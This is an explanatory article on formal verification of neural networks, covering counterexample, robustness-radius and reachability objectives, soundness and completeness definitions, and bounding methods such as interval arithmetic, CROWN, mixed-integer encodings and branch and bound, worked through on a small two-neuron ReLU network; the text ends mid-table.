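# Formal verification of neural networks: counterexamples, smallest adversarial perturbations and reachable sets

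## Networks, properties and verdicts

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a chosen set. A program called a verifier takes the network, a description of the input set and a rule for the outputs, and tries either to prove that the rule always holds or to find an input that breaks it. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, credit Zakrzewski with the first such method, published in 2001 for simple networks with one hidden layer. Verifying networks of practical interest became feasible around 2017, and since 2020 researchers have held a yearly competition between verifiers, VNN-COMP.

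A user can ask a verifier three questions: whether any allowed input makes the network break a given rule, what the smallest change to an input is that does so, and which outputs a set of inputs can produce. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020) call the answers counterexample, adversarial and reachability results in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, first circulated in 2019. All three questions use the same few definitions.

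### The network

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases (together, an affine map), and then applies an activation function to each result. The activation function at the centre of most verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which replaces negative values by zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer usually has no activation. With one hidden layer the network computes

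f(x) = W2 · ReLU(W1 · x + b1) + b2,

and a deeper network repeats the inner step. ReLU covers more ground than it seems to. Since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, a layer that takes the largest of several values, as many image networks do, reduces to ReLU layers as well.

A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
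h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

The hidden layer is the same as the first layer of the running example in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023). The output here adds the two neurons.

For any particular input, each ReLU neuron is either active, meaning that it receives a positive value and passes it on, or inactive, meaning that it outputs zero. The list of these states across the whole network is the input's activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, nothing nonlinear remains. ReLU then amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, and the formula above becomes W2 · D · (W1 · x + b1) + b2, which is affine in x. The inputs that share a pattern are the solutions of one linear inequality per neuron, so they fill a region with flat sides. The small network has four patterns:

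| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this pattern | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | 2·x1 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | x1 − x2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 |

In a deeper network, the argument applies layer by layer. If the first layer's states are fixed, the second layer's inputs are affine functions of x. If the second layer's states are also fixed, the same is true of the third layer's inputs, and so on to the output.

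The difficulty is that a network with n ReLU neurons has 2ⁿ conceivable activation patterns, and although many of them never occur, there is no fast way to tell how many do. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) work through a network with six hidden neurons in which only seven of the 64 conceivable patterns occur. They also prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, exact counting is intractable in general, even with a single hidden layer. They found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, some of which count patterns and some of which count pieces of the function. "Activation pattern" is the safer term because these differences had already led to minor errors in published work.

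### Properties

A property links two sets. The input set X contains the inputs under consideration, and the output set Y contains the outputs that are allowed for them. The property is the statement

if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y.

Some authors call the two halves of a property the precondition and the postcondition. A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. In practice, linear inequalities usually define both sets, because verifiers handle flat-sided sets well.

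A classifier of handwritten digits gives each of the ten digits a score and chooses the digit with the highest score as its label. If it correctly labels an image x0 as a 7, that label should stay the same under small changes to the image. X is therefore a norm ball, the set of all inputs x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, where the norm measures the distance from x0. Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so the "ball" is a cube in which every pixel can vary by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. Liu and colleagues note that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are common because they lead to linear constraints. Y is the set of score vectors in which the 7 scores higher than the other nine digits. This property, called local robustness, concerns only one image, so each image requires a separate property.

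The other standard example is a controller with a safety limit. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks developed for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes in the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories, and the lowest score marks the best one. One property is, roughly, that if the intruder is distant and much slower than the user's aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Here X is a block of flight situations that an engineer has described by ranges, with no reference input at its centre, and it can be very large.

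Both instances reduce to the same form. Bunel and colleagues append a few layers to the network so that the new output is a single number that is positive exactly when the original output obeys the rule. For the classifier, this number is the score for 7 minus the highest score for any other class. Verifying the property then means checking whether the minimum of the new output over X is positive.

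For the small network, let X be the whole square of inputs, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, and consider two properties:

- y stays below 2.5;
- y stays below 1.5.

### What testing leaves open

A few evaluations by hand:

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
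| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first five rows are consistent with both properties. The sixth row is a counterexample to "y stays below 1.5", and that one input is enough to prove the property false. Since y reaches 1.5 or more on 9/64 of the square, about 14%, five inputs drawn at random would all miss that part nearly half the time.

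The table of patterns proves that y stays below 2.5. On every input, y equals 2·x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0, and none of these exceeds 2 while both inputs lie between −1 and 1. A finite list of evaluations could not prove this, because the square contains infinitely many points and any unchecked point might be an exception.

Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" also applies to neural networks. The developers of ACAS Xu had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the simulated cases. With a proved limit on how fast the output can change, one can draw conclusions about inputs near a tested one, but computing such a limit is already a form of verification.

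An attack is a fast search for counterexamples that typically follows the network's gradient from many starting points towards a wrong answer. Even a strong attack can find nothing when counterexamples exist. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs and to classify correctly nearly everywhere else. They searched the norm ball containing each planted counterexample from 1,000 starting points, taking 5,000 steps from each, then ran a second suite of attacks and kept only the counterexamples that no attack had found. The 206 that remained were in networks with at most 75 inputs. On the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted inputs lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, inside balls of radius 0.5 and 0.2. Because these networks were built to have faults that are hard to find, the experiment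 does not estimate how often attacks miss faults in ordinary networks.

### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier gives one of three verdicts on a property: holds, violated or unknown. Running out of time counts as unknown, because the verifier has neither proved nor disproved the property. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, proved that the ACAS Xu threshold property above holds for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four.

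"Violated" is easier for an outsider to check than "holds" because it can come with a counterexample, and anyone can run the network on that input once and look at the output. The rules described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reflect this: when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A correct verdict of either sort earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150, so a tool gains from guessing only if it is right more than about 94% of the time.

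Most tools read properties in VNN-LIB, a shared file format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines its second version. The tools' answers can confuse newcomers because, in the competition, a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the property rather than the property itself. For "y stays below 1.5", the file would list the bounds on x1 and x2 together with y ≥ 1.5. The answer "unsat" (no input satisfies all the constraints) therefore means that the property holds, and "sat" means that it is violated.

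Liu and colleagues, like Kwiatkowska and Zhang, call a verifier sound if it returns "holds" only when the property holds. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property is violated. Neither is worth much alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "holds" is complete. A verifier that is both sound and complete, and that always finishes, always gives the right answer. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete because they replace the true set of outputs with a larger, simpler one. If the larger set extends outside Y, the true set may still lie inside it. Some verifiers then return "unknown". Others return "violated", which the definition of soundness permits but which may be a false alarm.

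Papers define these words differently, especially "complete". In the introduction to the same survey, a complete algorithm is one that returns "holds" whenever the property holds. This definition is weaker because it allows "unknown" when the property is violated. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) adopts the weaker definition and draws the odd but correct conclusion that an attack is complete if it returns "holds" whenever it finds no counterexample. Such an attack is also complete in the stricter sense, but it is not sound. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024), soundness covers both answers, so every counterexample must be genuine, and completeness requires a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Bunel and colleagues sort algorithms into "unsound", "incomplete" and "complete", where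 "unsound" means attacks and "complete" means algorithms that settle every property correctly.

Because of these differences, a reader comparing tools has to check whether a "sound but incomplete" tool gives a real counterexample when it reports "violated", and whether a "complete" tool is also sound. According to *Fast and Complete* (2020), verifiers that split a problem into cases and bound each one are complete only if the bounding step includes an extra check, but earlier work usually took their completeness for granted. The definitions also usually treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network computes with rounded ones.

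### Two classifications in one survey

The three verification questions differ in what the user gets back. A counterexample result is an input, an adversarial result is a distance, and a reachability result is a set of outputs. The code that Liu and colleagues published with their survey also has a result type for algorithms that return only a verdict.

The survey also classifies algorithms by method. Reachability methods pass a set of inputs through the network layer by layer. Optimization methods treat the network as a list of constraints and minimise or maximise a quantity subject to them. Search methods explore cases, such as smaller pieces of X or individual activation patterns, and nearly always use one of the other two techniques to determine which cases matter.

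Verification methods that use similar techniques can return different types of result. NSVerify and MIPVerify, two of the optimization methods in the survey, both translate the network into linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. NSVerify then searches for any input that breaks the rule, while MIPVerify computes how far the reference input can move before the rule breaks. Fast-Lin pushes bounds through the layers, as a reachability method does, but it returns a distance, a proved lower limit on the disturbance that an input can tolerate.

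"Reachability" names both an objective and a type of method. The objective is to determine which outputs the network can give on X, but a reachability method can be used for any of the three objectives. ExactReach uses one for the reachability objective itself, propagating sets until the final set gives the answer. ReluVal propagates intervals to help it search for a counterexample as it repeatedly halves the input range.

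## What each of the three objectives asks

The kind of answer depends on what the user fixes in advance. If the user fixes both the input set X and the output set Y, the answer is yes or no. If the user fixes Y and a reference input but leaves the size of the input set open, the answer is a number. If the user fixes only X, the answer is a set of outputs.

On the small network, one inequality covers all three cases. Suppose x1 and x2 both lie between −r and r, which is a box of radius r around the origin, and the rule is that y stays below t. By the table of activation patterns, the maximum of y on the box is 2r, reached at (r, 0), so the rule holds exactly when 2r < t. With r = 1 and t = 1.5, it fails. With t = 1.5 and r left open, it first fails at r = 0.75. With r = 1 and t left open, the outputs run from 0 to 2.

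### X and Y fixed: a verdict

In the notation of Liu and colleagues, a counterexample is an input x* with

x* ∈ X and f(x*) ∉ Y.

On the square, (1, 0) is one for "y stays below 1.5", while "y stays below 2.5" has none.

The VNN-LIB format suits this objective because each file fixes both sets. Version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues define, lets one query involve several networks and refer to their hidden layers. If a tool only answers such queries, a user who wants a distance or a range of outputs has to run a series of them.

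When a verifier treats the question as a minimisation, the minimum gives more information than the verdict alone. For the rule that y stays below t, the verifier minimises g(x) = t − y over X. Bunel and colleagues' *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) notes that a positive minimum is the margin by which the property holds, and that an input attaining a negative minimum is a counterexample. On the square, the minimum is 0.5 for t = 2.5 and −0.5 for t = 1.5. A minimum of exactly zero violates the strict rule "below t" but not "at most t".

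The verdict depends only on the sign of the minimum of g, so a verifier can stop once it has found an input with negative g or proved that g is positive everywhere on X. Users who want a stronger guarantee can add a margin to the rule. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) shows how to do this for a classifier by subtracting a number m from each score difference, so that the correct class's score must exceed every other class's score by more than m.

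### Y and a reference input fixed: a distance

The adversarial result is the distance from a reference input x0 to the nearest input whose output lies outside Y:

ε(x0, f, Y, p) = min ‖x − x0‖ₚ over all x with f(x) ∉ Y.

Here p selects the norm, and X does not appear. Liu and colleagues call the robustness radius the maximum allowable disturbance. They use the same phrase for the ε in a local robustness property, which can mislead readers because the user chooses that ε as a tolerance to check, while the radius depends on how the network behaves near x0.

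For the small network, if x0 is the origin and the rule is "y stays below 1.5", the ℓ∞ radius is 0.75. Every input with x1 = 0.75 and x2 between −0.75 and 0.75 lies at that distance and gives y = 1.5. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are also 0.75, but only (0.75, 0) attains them. The three radii are not always equal. From (−0.5, 0), the ℓ∞ radius is 1, because the input (0.5, 1) gives y = 1.5, while the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are both 1.25.

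For the property "y stays below 2.5", the ℓ∞ radius from the origin is 1.25. The square is the box of radius 1, so the property holds on all of it. The nearest inputs that violate the property have x1 = 1.25 and lie outside the square, where the network's formulas still apply. If the network accepted only inputs from the square, no input would violate the property and the radius would be infinite by convention. The allowed range of inputs therefore matters for images, because brightness has a lower and an upper limit. The radius is zero if the reference input itself violates the property.

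A classifier can violate a robustness property in several ways, one for each wrong class. For each of these classes, *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) computes the smallest ℓ∞ change to the input that makes that class's score equal or exceed the correct class's score. The smallest of these distances is the radius r*. Any ball around the input with a radius below r* gives a test problem whose correct verdict is "holds".

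The minimum in the definition exists only if there is a nearest rule-breaking input, and sometimes there is none. An input breaks the rule "y is at most 1.5" only if y is greater than 1.5. The distances to such inputs can be arbitrarily close to 0.75 but are always greater. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the radius as an infimum, the largest number that is no greater than any of these distances. The radius is then 0.75 for both "y is at most 1.5" and "y is below 1.5", but on the box of exactly that radius only the first rule holds, because (0.75, 0) violates the second.

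The meaning of Y also varies. Elsaleh and colleagues use it for the undesired outputs. In *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020), Strong, Wu and colleagues use Y for the allowed outputs when they define verification and for the undesired outputs when they define the smallest harmful perturbation.

### X fixed: a set of outputs

The reachability result is the set of all outputs that the network produces on X:

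R(X, f) = { f(x) : x ∈ X }.

Computing the reachable set R does not involve Y. A property holds exactly when R lies inside Y. For the small network on the square, R is the interval [0, 2]. The table of activation patterns shows that no output is below 0 or above 2, and the input (v/2, 0) produces the output v for every v in [0, 2].

For a single output, the lowest and highest reachable values are often enough. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018), Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska compute these values for a function of the network's outputs over a set of inputs. They assume Lipschitz continuity, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Every value between the lowest and highest is therefore reachable when the inputs form a box. The function can be one class's score, which gives the range of that score,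 or the largest lead of any other class over the predicted one, which shows whether the label can change. Their method finds the lowest and highest values to within a chosen tolerance, and the error in the resulting safety decision is at most twice that tolerance.

Separate ranges give less information when a network has several outputs. Suppose the small network returned h1 and h2 instead of their sum. Each ranges from 0 to 2 over the input square, but h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, so the reachable set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This is half the area of the two-by-two square that the separate ranges allow. Any rule that relates the two outputs, as a classifier's rule does, depends on this shape.

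### Getting one answer from another

A reachable set settles every property that has the same X. The interval [0, 2] shows that y stays below 2.5, that it does not stay below 1.5 and that it is never negative, without another run of the verifier. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats checking a property against the reachable set as a simple computation, since it only requires checking whether one set lies inside another. However, the interval does not identify a counterexample, because it shows that some input in the square gives y = 2 but not which input does.

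From the radius, a user can tell whether one rule holds on any ball around the same reference input, except the ball of exactly that radius. For example, if the radius is 0.75, "y stays below 1.5" holds on every smaller box around the origin and fails on every larger one. If the verifier also returns the nearest input that breaks the rule, that input is a counterexample for all the larger boxes.

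Checking one ball only bounds the robustness radius. If the rule holds on the ball of radius ε, the robustness radius is at least ε, and if there is a counterexample at distance d, it is at most d. Repeating the check with different values of ε can therefore narrow the range by bisection. Elsaleh and colleagues define the task as finding a lower and an upper bound that differ by no more than a chosen precision.

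This works because a proof stays valid if X shrinks or Y grows, and a counterexample stays valid if X grows or Y shrinks. A proof for one ball therefore covers every smaller ball with the same centre, and a counterexample in that ball also lies in every larger one.

A single reachable set also gives only a bound on the radius. On the box of radius 1, the interval [0, 2] extends past 1.5, so the radius is at most 1. Finding the exact value, 0.75, requires knowing how the reachable set grows with the box. For the small network, the reachable set on a box of radius r is [0, 2r].

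Computing a reachable set from yes-or-no questions is harder. A user can check whether the network can produce a particular output v by letting Y contain every output except v, so that any counterexample is an input that produces v, but each such question covers only one value. For a network with one output and a box of inputs, finding the two ends of the output range is enough, but there is no such shortcut for a set in many dimensions.

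### Input sets that are not balls

Liu and colleagues also give a test that turns a radius into a verdict. They state that the property is violated if

ε(x0, f, Y, p) < max ‖x − x0‖ₚ over all x in X,

that is, if X reaches further from the reference input than the radius. This is correct when X is a complete norm ball around x0 in the same norm, because the ball then contains some input that breaks the rule. The survey does not restrict the test to such sets, and its illustration draws X as a polygon.

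The test can fail for other sets. Let X be the left half of the square, with x1 from −1 to 0 and x2 from −1 to 1, and keep the origin as the reference input. The formula y = 2·x1 applies only where x1 is positive, so on X, y equals x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0. It never exceeds 1, so the property "y stays below 1.5" holds. The test still reports a violation, because the radius is 0.75 and X contains inputs at distance 1, such as (0, 1). The inputs at distance 0.75 that violate the property all have x1 = 0.75, which puts them outside X.

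The opposite inference is valid for any X. If the radius exceeds the distance to the farthest input in X, all of X lies within the safe distance, so the property holds.

Two changes repair the test. The first is to restrict the minimisation to inputs in X, so that the property is violated exactly when X contains an input that breaks the rule. The second is to measure distance from the centre of the box, with each coordinate in units of the box's half-width, which makes any box a norm ball. The left half of the square has centre (−0.5, 0) and half-widths 0.5 and 1. In these units its radius is 1 and the nearest input that breaks the rule, (1/6, 4/3), is at distance 4/3, so the property holds. The correction matters for controllers such as ACAS Xu, whose input sets have no reference input at their centre.

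### One-sided answers

Exact answers often take too much computation, so many tools return a bound instead. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* calls a proved lower or upper bound on a quantity a one-sided guarantee, and distinguishes methods that give one from methods whose lower and upper bounds converge. A lower bound proves something different from an upper bound.

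A successful attack gives an upper bound on the robustness radius, and a proof gives a lower bound. For example, if an attack searching around the origin finds that (1, 0) violates "y stays below 1.5", the radius for that property is at most 1, however poor the search was. If a verifier proves that the property holds on the box of radius 0.5, that radius is certified, and the true value is between 0.5 and 1. A failed attack does not raise the lower bound, and an "unknown" verdict changes neither bound.

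An over-approximation, the larger and simpler set that many incomplete verifiers compute in place of the reachable set, can prove that a property holds, but extending outside Y does not prove a violation. Two over-approximations of the small network's outputs on the square illustrate this:

- Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 2, so y lies in [0, 4].
- At the origin y is 0, and y changes by at most 2 for each unit of ℓ∞ distance, so y lies in [−2, 2].

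The interval [−2, 2] proves that y stays below 2.5, while [0, 4] does not. The interval [0, 4] extends past both 1.5 and 2.5, but y violates only the 1.5 limit, so an interval that extends past a limit is not evidence of a violation.

The same holds when a verifier uses the margin g. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025), a positive minimum of the relaxation proves the property, and any other result leaves it undetermined, even if the true minimum is positive. With [0, 4] and the limit 2.5, the computed margin is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, while the true margin is 0.5.

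The one exception is when an over-approximation lies entirely outside Y. Every input in X is then a counterexample, so the property is violated as long as X is not empty.

### The largest error and the full list of violations

Strong and colleagues observe that an individual yes-or-no question cannot determine the largest error within given bounds. They therefore define an output optimization problem: with X fixed, find the maximum of a weighted sum of the network's outputs,

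maximise cᵀf(x) over all x in X,

where the user chooses the weights c. Their example is a network that steers a car from camera images. If every pixel may be off by up to 5%, how far could the wheel turn by mistake? A loose bound is of little use for this purpose. Knowing only that the most extreme angle lies somewhere between −40 and 80 degrees would probably not support any guarantee about the car's behaviour.

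For the small network on the square, the maximum of y is 2, attained wherever x1 = 1. The maximum determines whether any given upper limit on y holds, and together with the minimum it gives the reachable interval. Any output that an attack finds is a lower bound on the maximum.

The largest error and the robustness radius are closely related. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), Massena, Friedrich and colleagues study both for networks that label every pixel of an image. They ask how badly the network can perform when an attacker has a fixed budget for changing the image, and how large a budget the attacker needs to push performance down to a given level. On the small network, both answers follow from the relation between box size and largest output. A box of radius r allows outputs up to 2r, so an output of t requires a radius of t/2. They consider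 the exact values infeasible to compute in practice and prove lower bounds on both, so the network may perform better than the certificate but not worse.

A counterexample shows that a problem exists but not how widespread it is. If one network violates a rule in a tiny region and another violates it across most of X, a verifier may return the same verdict and a single input for each. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), Marzari, Corsi and colleagues propose dividing the input range into finitely many points, counting those that violate the rule, and dividing by the total to get a violation rate. In their small worked example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points violate the rule, about 88%. The rate can help a developer choose between networks that all fail. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means no fast general method is known. The researchers prove that counting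 counterexamples is #P-complete, a counterpart of NP-completeness for counting problems, and expect counting to be harder than deciding whether one exists.

The violation rate still does not show where the violations lie. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), also by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, therefore defines the problem of listing all safe regions of X, and notes that the definition works equally well for unsafe ones. The unsafe set is

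{ x ∈ X : f(x) ∉ Y }.

Listing the unsafe inputs exactly is at least as hard as counting them, because a complete list yields the count. The software toolbox *ModelVerification.jl* (Wei, Marzari and colleagues, 2024) can enumerate safe and unsafe regions as well as run ordinary verification and attacks. One purpose of enumeration is to let developers repair a network by retraining it on the unsafe regions.

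For "y stays below 1.5" on the square, the unsafe set is the strip where x1 is at least 0.75, plus a small triangle at each end of the strip. One triangle has corners (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and the other is its mirror image at the bottom of the square. Together, the strip and triangles cover 9/64 of the square and contain every counterexample. The set's distance from the origin is 0.75, which is the robustness radius. In general, the distance and the radius are equal only if a nearest rule-breaking input lies inside X.

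| Objective or question | User fixes | Full answer | What the full answer proves | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | X and Y | A verdict, with an input if violated | Whether the property holds on X | "Below 1.5": violated at (1, 0); "below 2.5": holds |
| Adversarial | Y, a reference input and a norm | The robustness radius | Safety on every smaller ball, violation on every larger one | From the origin in ℓ∞: 0.75 for "below 1.5", 1.25 for "below 2.5" |
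| Reachability | X | The reachable set | The verdict for every Y with this X | [0, 2] |
| Largest output | X and the output weights | A maximum and an input that attains it | The verdict for every upper limit on that weighted output | 2, at (1, 0) among others |
| All violations | X and Y | The set of unsafe inputs | Where in X the rule fails, and on how much of it | "Below 1.5": 9/64 of the square; "below 2.5": none |

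## Bounding neurons and splitting cases

Each of the three objectives requires a verifier to establish facts about infinitely many inputs. Most current tools do this by combining bounding, which computes limits on the values that neurons can take over a set of inputs, with splitting, which divides the problem into cases when those limits are too loose.

On the small network, y is at most 2 for every input in the square. The methods below bound y without checking every activation pattern, which would be impossible with hundreds of neurons. The two hidden neurons' values before ReLU are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2.

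### Interval arithmetic

The method that requires the least computation keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron and computes each layer's limits from those of the layer before. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. The lower limit does the reverse. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives the limits on its output.

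For the small network, z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2], which gives the earlier interval [0, 4] for y. The upper limit is twice the true maximum because h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so it doesn't capture that both depend on x2 in opposite directions. Richer shapes such as zonotopes and star sets keep some of these relations between neurons.

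The limits also show which neurons cause difficulty. Let l and u be the lower and upper limits on a neuron's input z. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active on the whole input set, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive on the whole set. Neither case needs approximation. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, has a bend between its limits. Both neurons of the small network are unstable on the square.

### The triangle relaxation

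A relaxation of an unstable neuron replaces the bent line h = ReLU(z) with a region that contains it. The standard choice uses three linear inequalities:

h ≥ 0,
h ≥ z,
h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

The third is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together, the three enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region containing the ReLU graph between l and u.

With every ReLU relaxed, the network becomes a list of linear inequalities. Maximising y subject to them is a linear program, a type of problem that solvers handle quickly even with many variables. In the small network l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality is h ≤ z/2 + 1 for each neuron. Adding the two gives

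y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound falls from 4 to 3 because x2 cancels in the sum. The linear program reaches 3 at x = (1, 0), for example, with h1 = h2 = 1.5, but the real network gives y = 2 there. A solution of the relaxed problem is therefore only a candidate counterexample, which has to be checked by running the network on it.

### Backward bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every bound is slow when a network has thousands of neurons. The method CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, needs no solver. It places each neuron between two straight lines, one above and one below, and substitutes backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. For the upper bound on y:

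1. Start from the output: y = h1 + h2.
2. Both weights are positive, so replace each neuron by its upper line: y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1).
3. Substitute the definitions of z1 and z2: y ≤ x1 + 2.
4. Maximise over the input set: y ≤ 3.

If a neuron had a negative weight in step 1, the upper bound on y would need that neuron's lower line. In a deeper network, steps 2 and 3 repeat for each layer. Step 4 has a closed formula when the input set is an ℓp-norm ball of radius ε around x0. The maximum of c·x + d over this ball is c·x0 + d + ε‖c‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Here c = (1, 0), d = 2, ε = 1 and q = 1, so the maximum is again 3.

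The lines depend on l and u. A verifier finds these limits by treating each hidden neuron in turn as if it were the output, starting with the first layer. The method also works for activation functions other than ReLU, as long as they fit between two lines on [l, u]. For the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh functions, Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords as the lines.

The upper line of an unstable ReLU is the long side of the triangle. The lower line can be h ≥ α·z for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the choice can matter a great deal. With slopes α1 and α2, the lower bound on y is

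y ≥ α1·(x1 + x2) + α2·(x1 − x2),

whose minimum over the square is −2 times the larger slope. Slopes of 1 give −2, and slopes of 0 give 0, which is the true minimum. Fast-Lin, the earlier method that CROWN generalises, requires the lower line to be parallel to the upper one. Its slopes here are therefore ½, and its bound is −1.

No single slope is best for every network and property. *Fast and Complete* treats the slopes as free variables and improves them by gradient steps, a method now known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early costs precision but never soundness. For a lower bound, the aim is to maximise over α the minimum over x. (The formula printed in the paper minimises over both, which would select the worst slopes.)

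If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound because it also tunes the slopes used to compute l and u in the hidden layers, which makes the triangles smaller. The small network doesn't benefit from this because its only hidden layer receives affine functions of the inputs, so l and u are already exact.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

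An exact description of a ReLU needs a way to express "either active or inactive". A variable δ that must be 0 or 1 provides it. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give this form:

h ≥ 0,
h ≥ z,
h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ),
h ≤ u·δ.

If δ = 1, the third inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If δ = 0, the fourth becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and z cannot be positive. Stable neurons need no binary variable. A linear program that mixes binary variables such as δ with continuous ones is called a mixed-integer linear program.

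Maximising y under this encoding gives exactly 2, because the four settings of the two binary variables correspond to the four activation patterns.

If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the encoding's last two inequalities together allow h to be as large as u·(z − l)/(u − l), which is the triangle's upper line. A mixed-integer solver uses this relaxed version for its bounds while it searches over the values of δ, so loose limits l and u slow the search but never change the final answer. When Katz and colleagues encoded ReLUs for a general-purpose solver, they used one very large constant M in place of −l and u. With M = 100, the relaxed bound on the small network's output would be 101 instead of 3. The leading verifier α,β-CROWN therefore computes limits with α-CROWN before using a mixed-integer solver, which it does only for smaller networks, according to Ladner and colleagues.

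### Branch and bound

To prove "y stays below 2.5", the bounds of 4 and 3 are both too high. Branch and bound improves a loose bound by dividing the problem into cases:

1. Bound the output on the current case.
2. If the bound proves the property there, close the case.
3. If an input in the case breaks the rule, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise divide the case into smaller ones and repeat.

The cases form a tree, and the property holds once every leaf is closed. The upper bound for the whole problem is the largest upper bound on any leaf. The same procedure can find the maximum output, stopping when the overall bound equals the largest output found so far.

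A verifier can split cases by cutting the input set. Suppose it uses interval arithmetic and cuts the square at x2 = 0. On the upper half, z1 lies in [−1, 2] and z2 in [−2, 1], so h1 is at most 2, h2 is at most 1 and y is at most 3. The lower half is its mirror image, so the overall bound falls from 4 to 3. Cutting at x1 = 0 instead gives a bound of 2 on the left half, but on the right half z1 and z2 can each reach 2, so the overall bound stays at 4.

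The difference arises because the interval bound is loose in x2, which affects the two neurons in opposite directions. On any strip that includes x1 = 1, the bound is 2 plus the strip's height in x2. The bound is below 2.5 only if the height is less than 0.5, so repeated halving ends with eight strips of height 0.25, each with a bound of 2.25.

The other way is to split on a neuron's sign, which removes its bend in both cases. With the triangle relaxation, splitting on h1 first works as follows. Where h1 is inactive, y equals h2, which is at most 2, so that case closes. Where h1 is active, h1 equals x1 + x2 and only h2 remains relaxed:

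y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

This is still above 2.5, so the verifier also splits that case on h2. The result is a proof with three leaves.

| h1 | h2 | Upper bound on y | Largest value on the square |
|---|---|---|---|
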